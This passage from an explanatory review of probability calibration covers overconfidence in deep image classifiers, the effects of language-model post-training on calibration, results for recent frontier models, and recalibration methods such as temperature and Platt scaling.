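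Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The deep network was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for the old one. They then varied one feature at a time.

- **Depth and width.** ECE grew substantially as they added layers, and also as they made each layer wider.
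- **Batch normalisation.** This technique, which rescales the signals inside a network to make training easier, slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but made its calibration worse.
- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty on large weights, and networks trained with less of it were worse calibrated. Increasing the penalty kept improving calibration well after accuracy had peaked.

Guo and colleagues suggested a mechanism but did not claim that these features caused the miscalibration. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the training loss further by becoming more confident, as in the ten-case example. Larger networks with weaker penalties can increase their confidence further.

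One training run on CIFAR-100 shows the effect over time. Halfway through, a scheduled cut in the learning rate sharply reduced both the test error and the test log loss. The log loss then rose for the rest of the run, while the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

Log loss can rise while accuracy improves because it heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier is wrong 29% of the time and always gives its predicted class a probability of 80%. Its log loss is 0.63. If its error rate falls to 27% but its confidence rises to 95%, its log loss rises to 0.85.

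*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) measured the calibration and discrimination parts of the loss separately while training an image classifier. Calibration was best at one point in training and discrimination at another, and the total loss was lowest at a point that was best for neither. The paper also proves that the same can happen in logistic regression with normally distributed inputs. Discrimination there depends only on the direction of the weight vector, but calibration also depends on the vector's length, which has to match how well the direction separates the classes. Training can therefore improve the direction while making the vector much too long.

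### Does more data close the gap?

If overconfidence comes from fitting chance patterns in the training data, it should disappear when a model performs equally well on training cases and new ones. Suppose that no gentle correction of the predictions would lower the squared loss on the training cases, and that training and test losses differ by at most ε, both for the model and for every corrected version of it. Then no gentle correction can lower the test loss by more than 2ε. By the theorem on the post-processing gap, the smooth calibration error on new cases is therefore at most √(2ε), which is about 0.03 when ε is 0.0005.

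In *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022), Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues tested this idea directly. They trained networks to distinguish cars from trucks in a large collection of artificial images. Some networks trained on the same 10,000 images 100 times, and others trained once on each of a million different images. Both groups therefore processed a million images, counting repeats, but only the first could memorise its images.

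With fresh images, the ECE on test images stayed at or below about 0.05, even early in training when the network still made many mistakes. With reused images, the network was also well calibrated at first, but it became overconfident after about a thousand training steps. By the end, its confidence was close to 100% for nearly all its answers. Its ECE on the training images went to zero, while its ECE on test images approached its test error rate. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate, because ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy.

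This also explains two exceptions that Guo and colleagues noticed. Their networks for classifying house numbers and news articles had ECEs below 1%, and they were wrong on only 2% and 3% of cases, respectively. A model with 98% accuracy can't be overconfident by more than 2 points on average.

Carrell and colleagues found the same pattern in six kinds of network. The difference in ECE between training and test images was never larger than the difference in error rate. They do not expect this always to hold, and their main experiments used one artificial data set. They also measured the gap in error rates, whereas the argument about corrections concerns the gap in squared loss. But they held the number of training steps fixed and changed only whether images repeated, so the experiment is good evidence that reusing a small data set causes overconfidence.

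### Newer image classifiers

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Several of the newest families were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Two of the best, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, don't use convolutions, the small sliding filters that earlier image networks relied on. Larger models within a family tended to be slightly worse calibrated, but the differences between families were bigger.

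Developers pretrain many of these models on a huge collection of images, then fine-tune them on the task of interest. To test whether large data sets explain the improvement, Minderer and colleagues compared models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. The extra images consistently improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. After a correction for general overconfidence or underconfidence, the smaller of two models had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. The researchers suggest that a network's architecture affects calibration more than the number of pretraining images does.

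This is evidence against the simplest version of the data explanation, in which any additional images improve calibration. It doesn't contradict Carrell and colleagues, because Minderer and colleagues fine-tuned all three versions on the same ImageNet photographs. A network can still memorise those photographs, no matter how many other images it was trained on first.

Some pretraining does seem better than none. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs from wildlife cameras. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. After a further comparison, the researchers attributed this advantage to pretraining rather than to the pretrained models' larger size.

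The newest image classifiers tested in *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, so its average confidence was about 77% if its whole calibration curve lay above the diagonal. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038.

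More data can't explain this underconfidence. It brings a model's calibration on new cases closer to its calibration on the training cases. A model that has minimised log loss on its training cases can't be generally underconfident on them, because raising its confidence would lower the loss.

One possible cause of underconfidence is that developers no longer minimise plain log loss. With label smoothing, for example, they train a network to give the correct label a probability slightly below 100% and to spread the rest over all the labels. With 10% smoothing and 1,000 classes, the target for the correct label is about 90%, even when the image is unambiguous. In the study by Minderer and colleagues, the only model family trained with label smoothing was also the only strongly underconfident one. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, and training methods such as altering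 the images as possible causes for their models, but did not test them separately.

They also fine-tuned four networks, two recent and two older, on four medical data sets, each with between 780 and about 109,000 images. On ImageNet the recent models had been more accurate but worse calibrated, but on the medical images the two convolutional networks, one older and one recent, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. Results from ImageNet are therefore a poor guide to how well calibrated a classifier will be in a hospital.

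### When new cases are harder

Distribution shift can make a model overconfident even if it had unlimited training data and was perfectly calibrated on its training distribution. Suppose a single measurement x is normally distributed with variance 1 in each of two equally common classes, with mean −1 in one class and +1 in the other. The true logit is then 2x, which logistic regression can learn exactly. Now suppose a worse instrument doubles the variance. The true logit becomes x, but the model still outputs 2x, so its probabilities are too close to 0 or 1.

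| Forecast | True frequency with the worse instrument |
|---|---|
| 99% | 91% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 70% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% |

The model gives the measurements as much weight as before, although they are now less informative. The noise also produces more extreme measurements, and therefore more extreme forecasts. A better instrument would make the model underconfident. Shift leads to overconfidence when it makes cases harder and the model's confidence doesn't fall to match. A change in the base rate, as at the second clinic in the earlier example, can instead make every forecast too low or too high.

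The usual test for image classifiers adds blur, noise, fog and other damage to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Minderer and colleagues found that most models were slightly overconfident on the original photographs and became more so as the damage increased. Calibration worsened more slowly in the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer families than in the others. Larger models also held up better under severe damage, although they were slightly worse calibrated on the originals.

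Models that start out underconfident can seem to become better calibrated when the data shift. Hekler and colleagues tested their classifiers on a second set of ImageNet photographs, which other researchers had collected later by the same procedure. ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older models but fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the three recent ones. The shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, which partly cancelled the recent models' underconfidence. Minderer and colleagues had already seen this in their underconfident family of models, and warned that such models are better calibrated only at a particular amount of shift, not in general. Hekler and colleagues also tested fine-tuned models on damaged photographs of skin lesions, and there ECE rose with the error rate for every network, including the recent ones.

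ImageNet-A, a popular test, exaggerates the effect of shift. Researchers selected its 7,500 natural photographs because a standard network, ResNet-50, misclassified them. If we keep only a model's mistakes, its accuracy on them is zero whatever its confidence was, so even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident. Other networks that tend to make the same mistakes will also look worse than they would on an unselected sample of difficult photographs. The second set of ImageNet photographs doesn't have this problem, because nobody chose its images for being misclassified.

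## Are language models calibrated?

Language models that have only learned to predict text are usually well calibrated when they answer questions directly. Further training to follow instructions or earn rewards usually makes them overconfident. The confidence chatbots state in words ranges from nearly calibrated to far too high, and calibration tends to be worst on hard questions.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Developers first train a base model to minimise log loss on the next token over a huge collection of text. They then train it further using example answers, human preferences between answers, or automatic checks of whether an answer is right. The result is called a post-trained model.

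### Three sources of a probability

Suppose we ask a model which city hosted the 1900 Olympics. We can measure its confidence in "Paris" in three ways, and the invented numbers below illustrate how the results can differ.

| Source | How to get the number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | Offer four cities labelled A to D and read off the probability of each letter | 74% for the letter next to "Paris" |
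| Repeated samples | Let the model answer 50 times in its own words and group the answers by meaning | 35 of 50 answers mean Paris, so 70% |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model to write a probability with its answer | "95%" |

We can use any of these numbers as the model's confidence in its top answer and draw a calibration curve over several hundred questions, as we would for an image classifier.

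Next-token probabilities measure a model's confidence in an answer only when a single token determines that answer. If the model answers freely, the probability is split among phrasings such as "Paris", "It was Paris" and "The 1900 Games took place in Paris". Sampling many answers and counting how many agree in meaning avoids this problem, but it is slow and adds noise. With 50 samples, a share of 70% has a standard error of about 6 points. Asking the model to state its confidence takes little compute and works with any chatbot, but the model generates that number as text, so it need not match the probabilities behind the answer.

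### The early curves

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that calibration improved with size. They also showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and measured the probability of the token "true". In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the base model's calibration curve for multiple-choice questions was close to the diagonal, but the post-trained model's was much further from it.

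The base model's good calibration curve fits the theory in the section on log loss, because the answer's letter is a single token and training penalises wrong probabilities for single tokens. It's less obvious why a base model should be calibrated about the meaning of a whole sentence, which training doesn't score directly.

### Calibration in meaning

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple tested this on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in both base and post-trained versions. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems (one at school level, one mostly at competition level) and two sets of factual questions. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for the mathematics problems, after reasoning step by step. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers,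 used another language model to group them by meaning where necessary, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence.

Across more than 650 of these experiments, nearly all the base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, unlike in the earlier multiple-choice results. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

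Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. On the school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often won by a small margin. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 make different mistakes. The confidence is then 60%, which is a good estimate of how often a single attempt succeeds but too low for the most common answer, which is right nearly every time. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on the school problems but overconfident on the harder ones.

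### Predicting an answer before writing it

Nakkiran and colleagues explain these results by the link between calibration and log loss. Suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on many questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. The model could lower its log loss by giving its top answer a lower probability on those questions. An image classifier could do this by adjusting one output, but a language model has no single output for an answer such as "Paris", so it would have to adjust the probabilities of individual tokens, starting with the first.

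Suppose the answer to the Olympics question begins with "Paris", "The" or "Rome", and 60% of the answers that begin with "The" go on to name Paris. The total for Paris is then 40% + 50% × 0.6 = 70%. Lowering it to 60% means changing the odds from 7:3 to 3:2, so every answer that means Paris must have its probability multiplied by r = 9/14, or about 0.64, before all the probabilities are rescaled. The new probability of each first word is proportional to

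old probability × (r g + 1 − g),

where g is the share of answers beginning with that word that end up meaning Paris.

| First word | Old probability | g | Factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 40% | 1 | 0.64 | 34.3% |
| The | 50% | 0.6 | 0.79 | 52.4% |
| Rome | 10% | 0 | 1 | 13.3% |

The same formula applies to every later word. After "The", the share of answers that name Paris falls from 60% to 49%, so the total for Paris is 34.3% + 52.4% × 0.49 = 60%.

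To make this correction, the model has to predict its own answers before writing them. It needs the 70% to place the question in the group that needs correcting, and g to adjust each word. It doesn't need information about which answer is right. Predicting its own answers should be easy for a short factual question but hard for a long calculation, where the model usually can't predict its conclusion until it has worked through the steps. This would explain why step-by-step reasoning disrupts calibration even in base models.

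Nakkiran and colleagues prove two of the argument's three parts. The first is that a model is perfectly calibrated in meaning if and only if no correction of this kind lowers its log loss. The other is that a small addition to the model could make the correction if it had the values of g. The step connecting them is the conjecture from the section on log loss, that training finds any correction that is easy to learn.

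They tested the idea by training a small add-on for base models of five sizes. Straight after the question, the add-on had to give the final answers that the model would normally reach by the end of its response. Across the five sizes and three answer styles, calibration was better where the add-on predicted the model's answers more accurately. The evidence is only a correlation over 15 cases, and most of the poorly calibrated ones involved step-by-step reasoning, which could harm calibration in other ways too.

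The theory also assumes that the questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration on questions about common misconceptions, because people often write wrong answers to them. They also suggest why base language models are more consistently calibrated than image classifiers. Developers of language models watch the log loss on new text and stop training before it rises, but developers of image classifiers often continue as long as accuracy improves.

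### Why rewards don't have the same effect

Post-training often replaces log loss with a reward for correct or preferred answers. Suppose that, among questions a model can't tell apart, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. If the model gives A with probability q and earns 1 point for a correct answer, its expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

| Probability of giving A | Expected log loss | Expected reward |
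|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.66 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.70 |

Log loss is lowest at the true probability of 70%, but the reward keeps rising until the probability reaches 100%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for whole responses. If training rewards only correctness and nothing encourages variety, the model earns the maximum reward only by putting all its probability on correct responses, whether one or several. Confidence of 100% is calibrated on questions the model always gets right, but the model is miscalibrated if it is just as confident on new questions that it gets wrong.

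Training on preferences can push probabilities to extremes even when it uses a form of log loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Let d be how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one. The loss for each pair is −ln σ(βd), where σ is the sigmoid function and β is a setting the developer chooses. If A is the preferred answer in 70% of pairs and B in the rest, the average loss is lowest when σ(βd) = 0.7 for A, which means d = 0.85/β. At β = 0.05, a value used in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), d is about 17, so the odds of A against B would grow by a factor of about 23 million. Training moves the odds in that direction but stops long before that point. The 70% is a calibrated probability that A is preferred to B, but the model's probability of giving A approaches 100%.

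A reward that depends only on the answer has no direct effect on stated confidence, because a model gets the same reward for writing "95%" as for writing "60%". But people may prefer the higher number. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, cite evidence that the reward models used in post-training, which imitate human judgements, often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. Benchmarks can have a similar effect. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats a point from Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most benchmarks give zero for "I don't know" as well as for a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

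### Before and after post-training

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects to measure how post-training affected the calibration of six models. They used next-token probabilities and counted all four options for each question. They also tested whether the chat format, which marks text as coming from the user or the assistant, caused the effect. The table gives the ECE.

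| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training made calibration worse for all six, adding 0.13 on average, and the chat format added another 0.03. Accuracy rose by about 5 points over the two steps, but the average Brier score got worse, so the loss of calibration outweighed the gain in accuracy.

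The developers of these models used several kinds of post-training, so the table can't show which kind worsens calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than the third, which had also been trained with DPO. *Know When You're Wrong* reports the same pattern for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on correct answers gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning made calibration worse, as did DPO on the same data.

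An older study fits less well. Zhu and colleagues (2023), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that instruction tuning and synthetic training data were main causes of miscalibration. Instruction tuning usually means fitting example answers with log loss. But a network can memorise a small set of examples, as image classifiers do, so fine-tuning with log loss doesn't guarantee calibration either.

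Post-training can also raise a model's confidence without changing its answer. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained models layer by layer, converting each layer's internal signals into a provisional answer. When both versions of a Llama model chose the same final answer, their provisional answers were nearly the same throughout, but the post-trained version was more confident at the end. When their final answers differed, their provisional answers diverged sharply at one of the middle layers. Three post-trained models in the study had ECEs of 0.11, 0.17 and 0.24.

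Ma and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence, measured from the token probabilities of its responses, during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They tested the model on a 2024 competition, with eight attempts at each problem. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy also improved, but overconfidence, counted only in bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.31 to 0.36. Most of the overconfidence was therefore present before this training. The rise in confidence is clearer than the rise in overconfidence, because the competition has only 30 problems and token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about the answer.

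### Judging its own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the six models to judge proposed answers. They measured confidence by the probability a model gave to "true", a percentage it stated, or a phrase it chose, such as "somewhat high". The table shows the average ECE.

| Version | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Post-trained, chat format | 0.29 | 0.61 |

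Good calibration in a base model's token probabilities evidently doesn't carry over to the probabilities it writes out. The test is harsh because each model had to give a probability for all four options, and only one was right. A model that gave 90% every time would have an ECE of 0.65 (0.90 − 0.25). In ordinary use, a chatbot gives a probability only for the answer it has chosen, which is right more often.

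The researchers then put the same answer either in the assistant's part of the conversation, as if the model had written it, or in the user's part. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 points when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", 18 points with percentages and 27 points with phrases. The effect varied widely between models. With percentages, it was 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model and less than 2 points for the larger Llama model.

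Since the answers were identical, their quality can't explain the difference. Moving the answer to the user's part also improved calibration, but the models were still overconfident about answers presented as the user's.

### Confidence in words

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 post-trained models to state probabilities on six sets of questions, following an analysis plan registered in advance. The models stated an average probability of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test but mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where their accuracy was very high.

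This hard–easy effect is also common in people, but it doesn't prove miscalibration by itself. A forecaster who always gives the base rate of rain is calibrated, yet she looks overconfident on dry days and underconfident on rainy days. Sorting questions by how often models got them right can make calibrated models look miscalibrated in the same way, because the models may have had no way to tell which questions were hard.

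One of the six question sets avoids this problem. Each prompt gives a person's sex and the age they have already reached, and the model predicts their age at death and gives the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The width of the range indicates how hard the question is, and US life tables give the true probability, so the comparison doesn't depend on chance outcomes. The models' probabilities rose as the range widened, but not enough. They gave 34% for a range of 1 year either way, when the true probability was 10%, and 81% for 20 years, when the true probability was 92%.

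Most of that error came from models that answer without extended reasoning. The table gives the averages for all the life-expectancy questions.

| Models | Stated | True probability | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 |

The good result for reasoning models doesn't necessarily conflict with the harm that step-by-step reasoning did in the sampling experiments, because the two studies measured different probabilities. The explanation by Nakkiran and colleagues requires a model to predict its answer before it starts writing, whereas a stated probability comes after the reasoning and can reflect how the reasoning went. The reasoning and non-reasoning models also differ in size and training, and the life tables may have been in some models' training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

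On harder questions, a model's stated confidence can fall very little even when it doesn't know the answer. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, and SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions without answer options. Four of the models are shown here.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA ECE | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE |
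|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 0.026 | 30% | 0.527 |
| Grok-3 | 91% | 0.059 | 33% | 0.601 |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 0.035 | 21% | 0.705 |
| Phi-4 | 81% | 0.142 | 9% | 0.841 |

If GPT-4o was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 95% on the medical questions and 92% on the factual ones, a drop of only 3 points, while its accuracy fell by 70. The small calibration errors on MedQA may therefore be weak evidence of self-knowledge, since a model that assigns 95% confidence to every answer looks calibrated on any test where it is right 95% of the time.

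SimpleQA exaggerates the problem somewhat, as ImageNet-A does for image classifiers, because its creators selected questions that were hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. But Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on the same questions when confidence was measured by counting repeated samples. Wu and colleagues also found that asking for three possible answers, with a probability for each, reduced overconfidence in all five models they tried it on, with little effect on accuracy.

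Post-trained models can also be underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each asked three times. Some questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question. Its Brier score was 0.103, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's and slightly better than the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was among the newest models.

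GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort. More reasoning therefore improved the score only up to the standard setting, and that improvement may have come from better accuracy rather than better calibration.

### The 2026 frontier models

In September, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reported stated confidence for two more recent models. The models answered 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. In one condition they received only the documents that contained the answer, and in the other those documents were mixed with many irrelevant ones. Most answers came with a stated confidence of at least 90%, and the table covers only those answers.

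| Model | Documents | Answers | Average stated | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant only | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | All | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant only | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |

Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated at the top of its confidence range but overconfident just below it. Across both conditions, it gave 46 answers a confidence in the 80s, averaging 86%, and 65% of them were right. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly every answer a confidence above 90%, so its confidence hardly helped to identify its mistakes.

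Three attempts at the same question are not independent, so the sample is closer to 41 cases than to 123. A calibrated model with 98.5% confidence should still get fewer than one of 41 questions wrong on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol got the equivalent of seven wrong when it had only the relevant documents. Faulty marking explains some of this. The automatic grader rejected correct answers in formats it didn't recognise, such as a date written differently, and a more flexible version changed 46 of roughly 1,470 verdicts across six models from wrong to right. Spread evenly across the models, those corrections would raise accuracy by about 3 points, much less than the 16-point gap between confidence and accuracy. But Sánchez warns that several of the study's conclusions depend on the grader, and a larger review of the marking was still provisional.

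Khaitan and colleagues tested a version of the same OpenAI model on open conjectures, and it was far more overconfident. It had to give its probability before attempting the problem, whereas on the financial documents it gave its probability together with a finished answer. They suggest repeating their experiment with Claude Fable 5.1, which would show whether Fable's better calibration on documents extends to problems it has not yet tried to solve.

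## Can a finished model's probabilities be corrected?

We can often correct a finished model's probabilities without retraining it. Recalibration passes them through a function fitted on held-out data, which might change every 90% prediction to 80%. This usually removes most of the miscalibration when new cases resemble the held-out ones, but it can make calibration worse when they don't. Corrections that use only the model's output can't improve how well it separates likely events from unlikely ones.

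### The main methods

In the table below, p is the model's probability, z is its logit, and σ is the sigmoid function.

| Method | Corrected probability | Numbers to fit | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z/T) | 1 | Can't correct a wrong base rate |
| Platt scaling | σ(az + b) | 2 | Stretches high and low logits by the same factor |
| Beta calibration | σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c) | 3 | Can't reproduce sudden steps |
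| Histogram binning | Frequency of the event in p's bin | One per bin | Noisy in small bins, and erases differences within a bin |
| Isotonic regression | Best-fitting curve that never falls | Depends on the data | Can output 0% or 100% after very few cases |

Platt scaling corrects forecasts with the same logistic regression that gave us the calibration slope and intercept. For the diagnostic model at the second clinic, whose logits were all 1.35 too low, a = 1 and b = 1.35 correct every forecast exactly. Temperature scaling drops the constant b and divides every logit by a single number T, the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes forecasts less extreme, but no temperature changes a 50% forecast. At the second clinic, 79% of patients with a 50% forecast were ill, so no temperature could correct the model.

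Some researchers apply Platt's formula to the probability instead of the logit, which gives σ(ap + b). No choice of a and b returns every p unchanged, so this version alters forecasts even when they are already well calibrated. With a = 4 and b = −2, for example, forecasts near 50% barely change, but 90% becomes 83%.

Kull, Silva Filho and Flach introduced beta calibration in 2017. It sets the log-odds of the corrected probability to a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c, where p is the original forecast. The weight a matters most at low probabilities and b at high ones. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a forecast of 10% stays at about 10%, but one of 90% becomes 74%. This correction suits a model that is overconfident only at high probabilities. When a = b, beta calibration is the same as Platt scaling.

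Some errors need a more flexible curve than Platt scaling provides. The logistic regression for two overlapping classes had a staircase-shaped calibration curve, but Platt scaling would change nothing because the calibration slope was already 1 and the intercept 0. Isotonic regression could replace the forecasts with the true values of 0%, 50% and 100%. But this flexibility is risky with little data. In the eight-case example from the section on drawing curves, isotonic regression fitted 100% to the highest forecast because of a single event. If the event did not happen the next time the model made that forecast, the log loss would be infinite.

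With more than two classes, temperature scaling divides all the logits by T before converting them to probabilities. If only the probabilities are available, raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one gives the same result. At T = 1.55, a forecast of 60% dry, 30% rain and 10% snow becomes 51%, 33% and 16%. The order of the classes never changes, so the favoured answer and the model's accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other correction that is linear in the logits always keeps the favoured answer.

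### A temperature for the running table

The calibration slope of the running table was 0.65, and dividing logits by 1.55 is the same as multiplying them by 0.65.

| Stated probability | Logit | Logit ÷ 1.55 | Corrected probability | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.20 | −1.42 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | −0.85 | −0.55 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
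| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.42 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

This lowers the log loss on the 100 cases from 0.603 to 0.579. Replacing every forecast with its observed frequency would lower it only to 0.578, so fitting one number gives almost all the improvement that fitting five could.

However, we fitted and judged the temperature on the same cases, and there were only 100. The 95% confidence interval for the slope ran from 0.35 to 0.94, so the right correction for a 90% forecast could be anything from 68% to 89%. If the forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, chance alone would typically have led us to change a 90% forecast to about 86% or 93%, making it worse.

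### Why log loss works at this stage

Developers normally choose the temperature by minimising log loss, the same penalty that produced the overconfident model. Mattei and Loureiro call this an apparent paradox. The main difference is that developers fit the temperature on held-out cases, which the model could not memorise and sometimes gets wrong.

The earlier model's favoured label was right in all ten training cases but is right in only 90% of new ones. If training stopped at a weight of 10, the log loss on a large held-out set would still be lowest at a weight of 2.2. Temperature scaling would bring the weight down to that value by dividing the logits by about 4.6.

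Fitting only a single temperature, T, also helps because it leaves almost no room to fit accidental patterns. Mattei and Loureiro show that the log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so the search can't get stuck in a false minimum. Guo and colleagues found the best temperature in ten steps, in a fraction of a second.

Recalibration applies a function to the model's output alone. As we saw in the section on log loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function of its predictions would lower its expected log loss. Training searches for good functions of the inputs and may miss the function of the output that would correct the model, while recalibration searches for that function directly. It finds a perfect correction only if the chosen method can represent one, which is why temperature scaling fails at the second clinic even with unlimited data.

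If the original forecasts in the running table were right, their expected log loss would be 0.476, but their actual log loss was 0.603. Raising the temperature increases the expected loss and, at first, reduces the actual loss. At the best temperature, both are 0.579. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the two losses always match at the best temperature, for any number of classes. That temperature removes overconfidence on average, but parts of the calibration curve can still be wrong.

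They trace the idea to Cox, who in 1958 used the same single number to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated. They also describe an alternative, which is to choose the temperature that makes the average confidence equal the accuracy. For the running table, this gives a temperature of 1.51 instead of 1.55.

### The comparison of 2017

Guo and colleagues tested six correction methods on 19 combinations of a network and a data set. The table gives the ECE for some of them, in per cent. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and stochastic depth skips layers at random during training.

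| Network and data | Uncorrected | Temperature | Histogram binning | Isotonic | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 layers, CIFAR-100 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 25.49 |
| 110 layers with stochastic depth, CIFAR-100 | 12.67 | 0.96 | 2.46 | 4.16 | 20.09 |
| 5 layers, CIFAR-100 | 4.85 | 2.02 | 6.48 | 2.35 | 13.24 |
| 152 layers, ImageNet | 5.48 | 1.86 | 4.36 | 4.77 | – |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 6.63 | 1.84 | 1.93 | 1.65 | 1.84 |
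| Reuters news articles | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 1.58 |

Temperature scaling cut the ECE of the 110-layer network with stochastic depth from 12.67% to 0.96%. This is about as low as the test could measure, because with 10,000 test images and 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of roughly 1% by chance. Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE of any method for 10 of the 15 image classifiers. It did not have the lowest for any of the four text classifiers, but it was usually close. On the Reuters articles, where the network was already well calibrated, five of the six methods raised the ECE.

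Matrix scaling extends Platt scaling to many classes by letting each corrected logit depend on all the original logits. With 100 classes, it has 10,100 parameters. Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 held-out photographs to fit them on, and the method overfitted, leaving the network worse calibrated than before. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and about a million parameters, the fitting did not converge.

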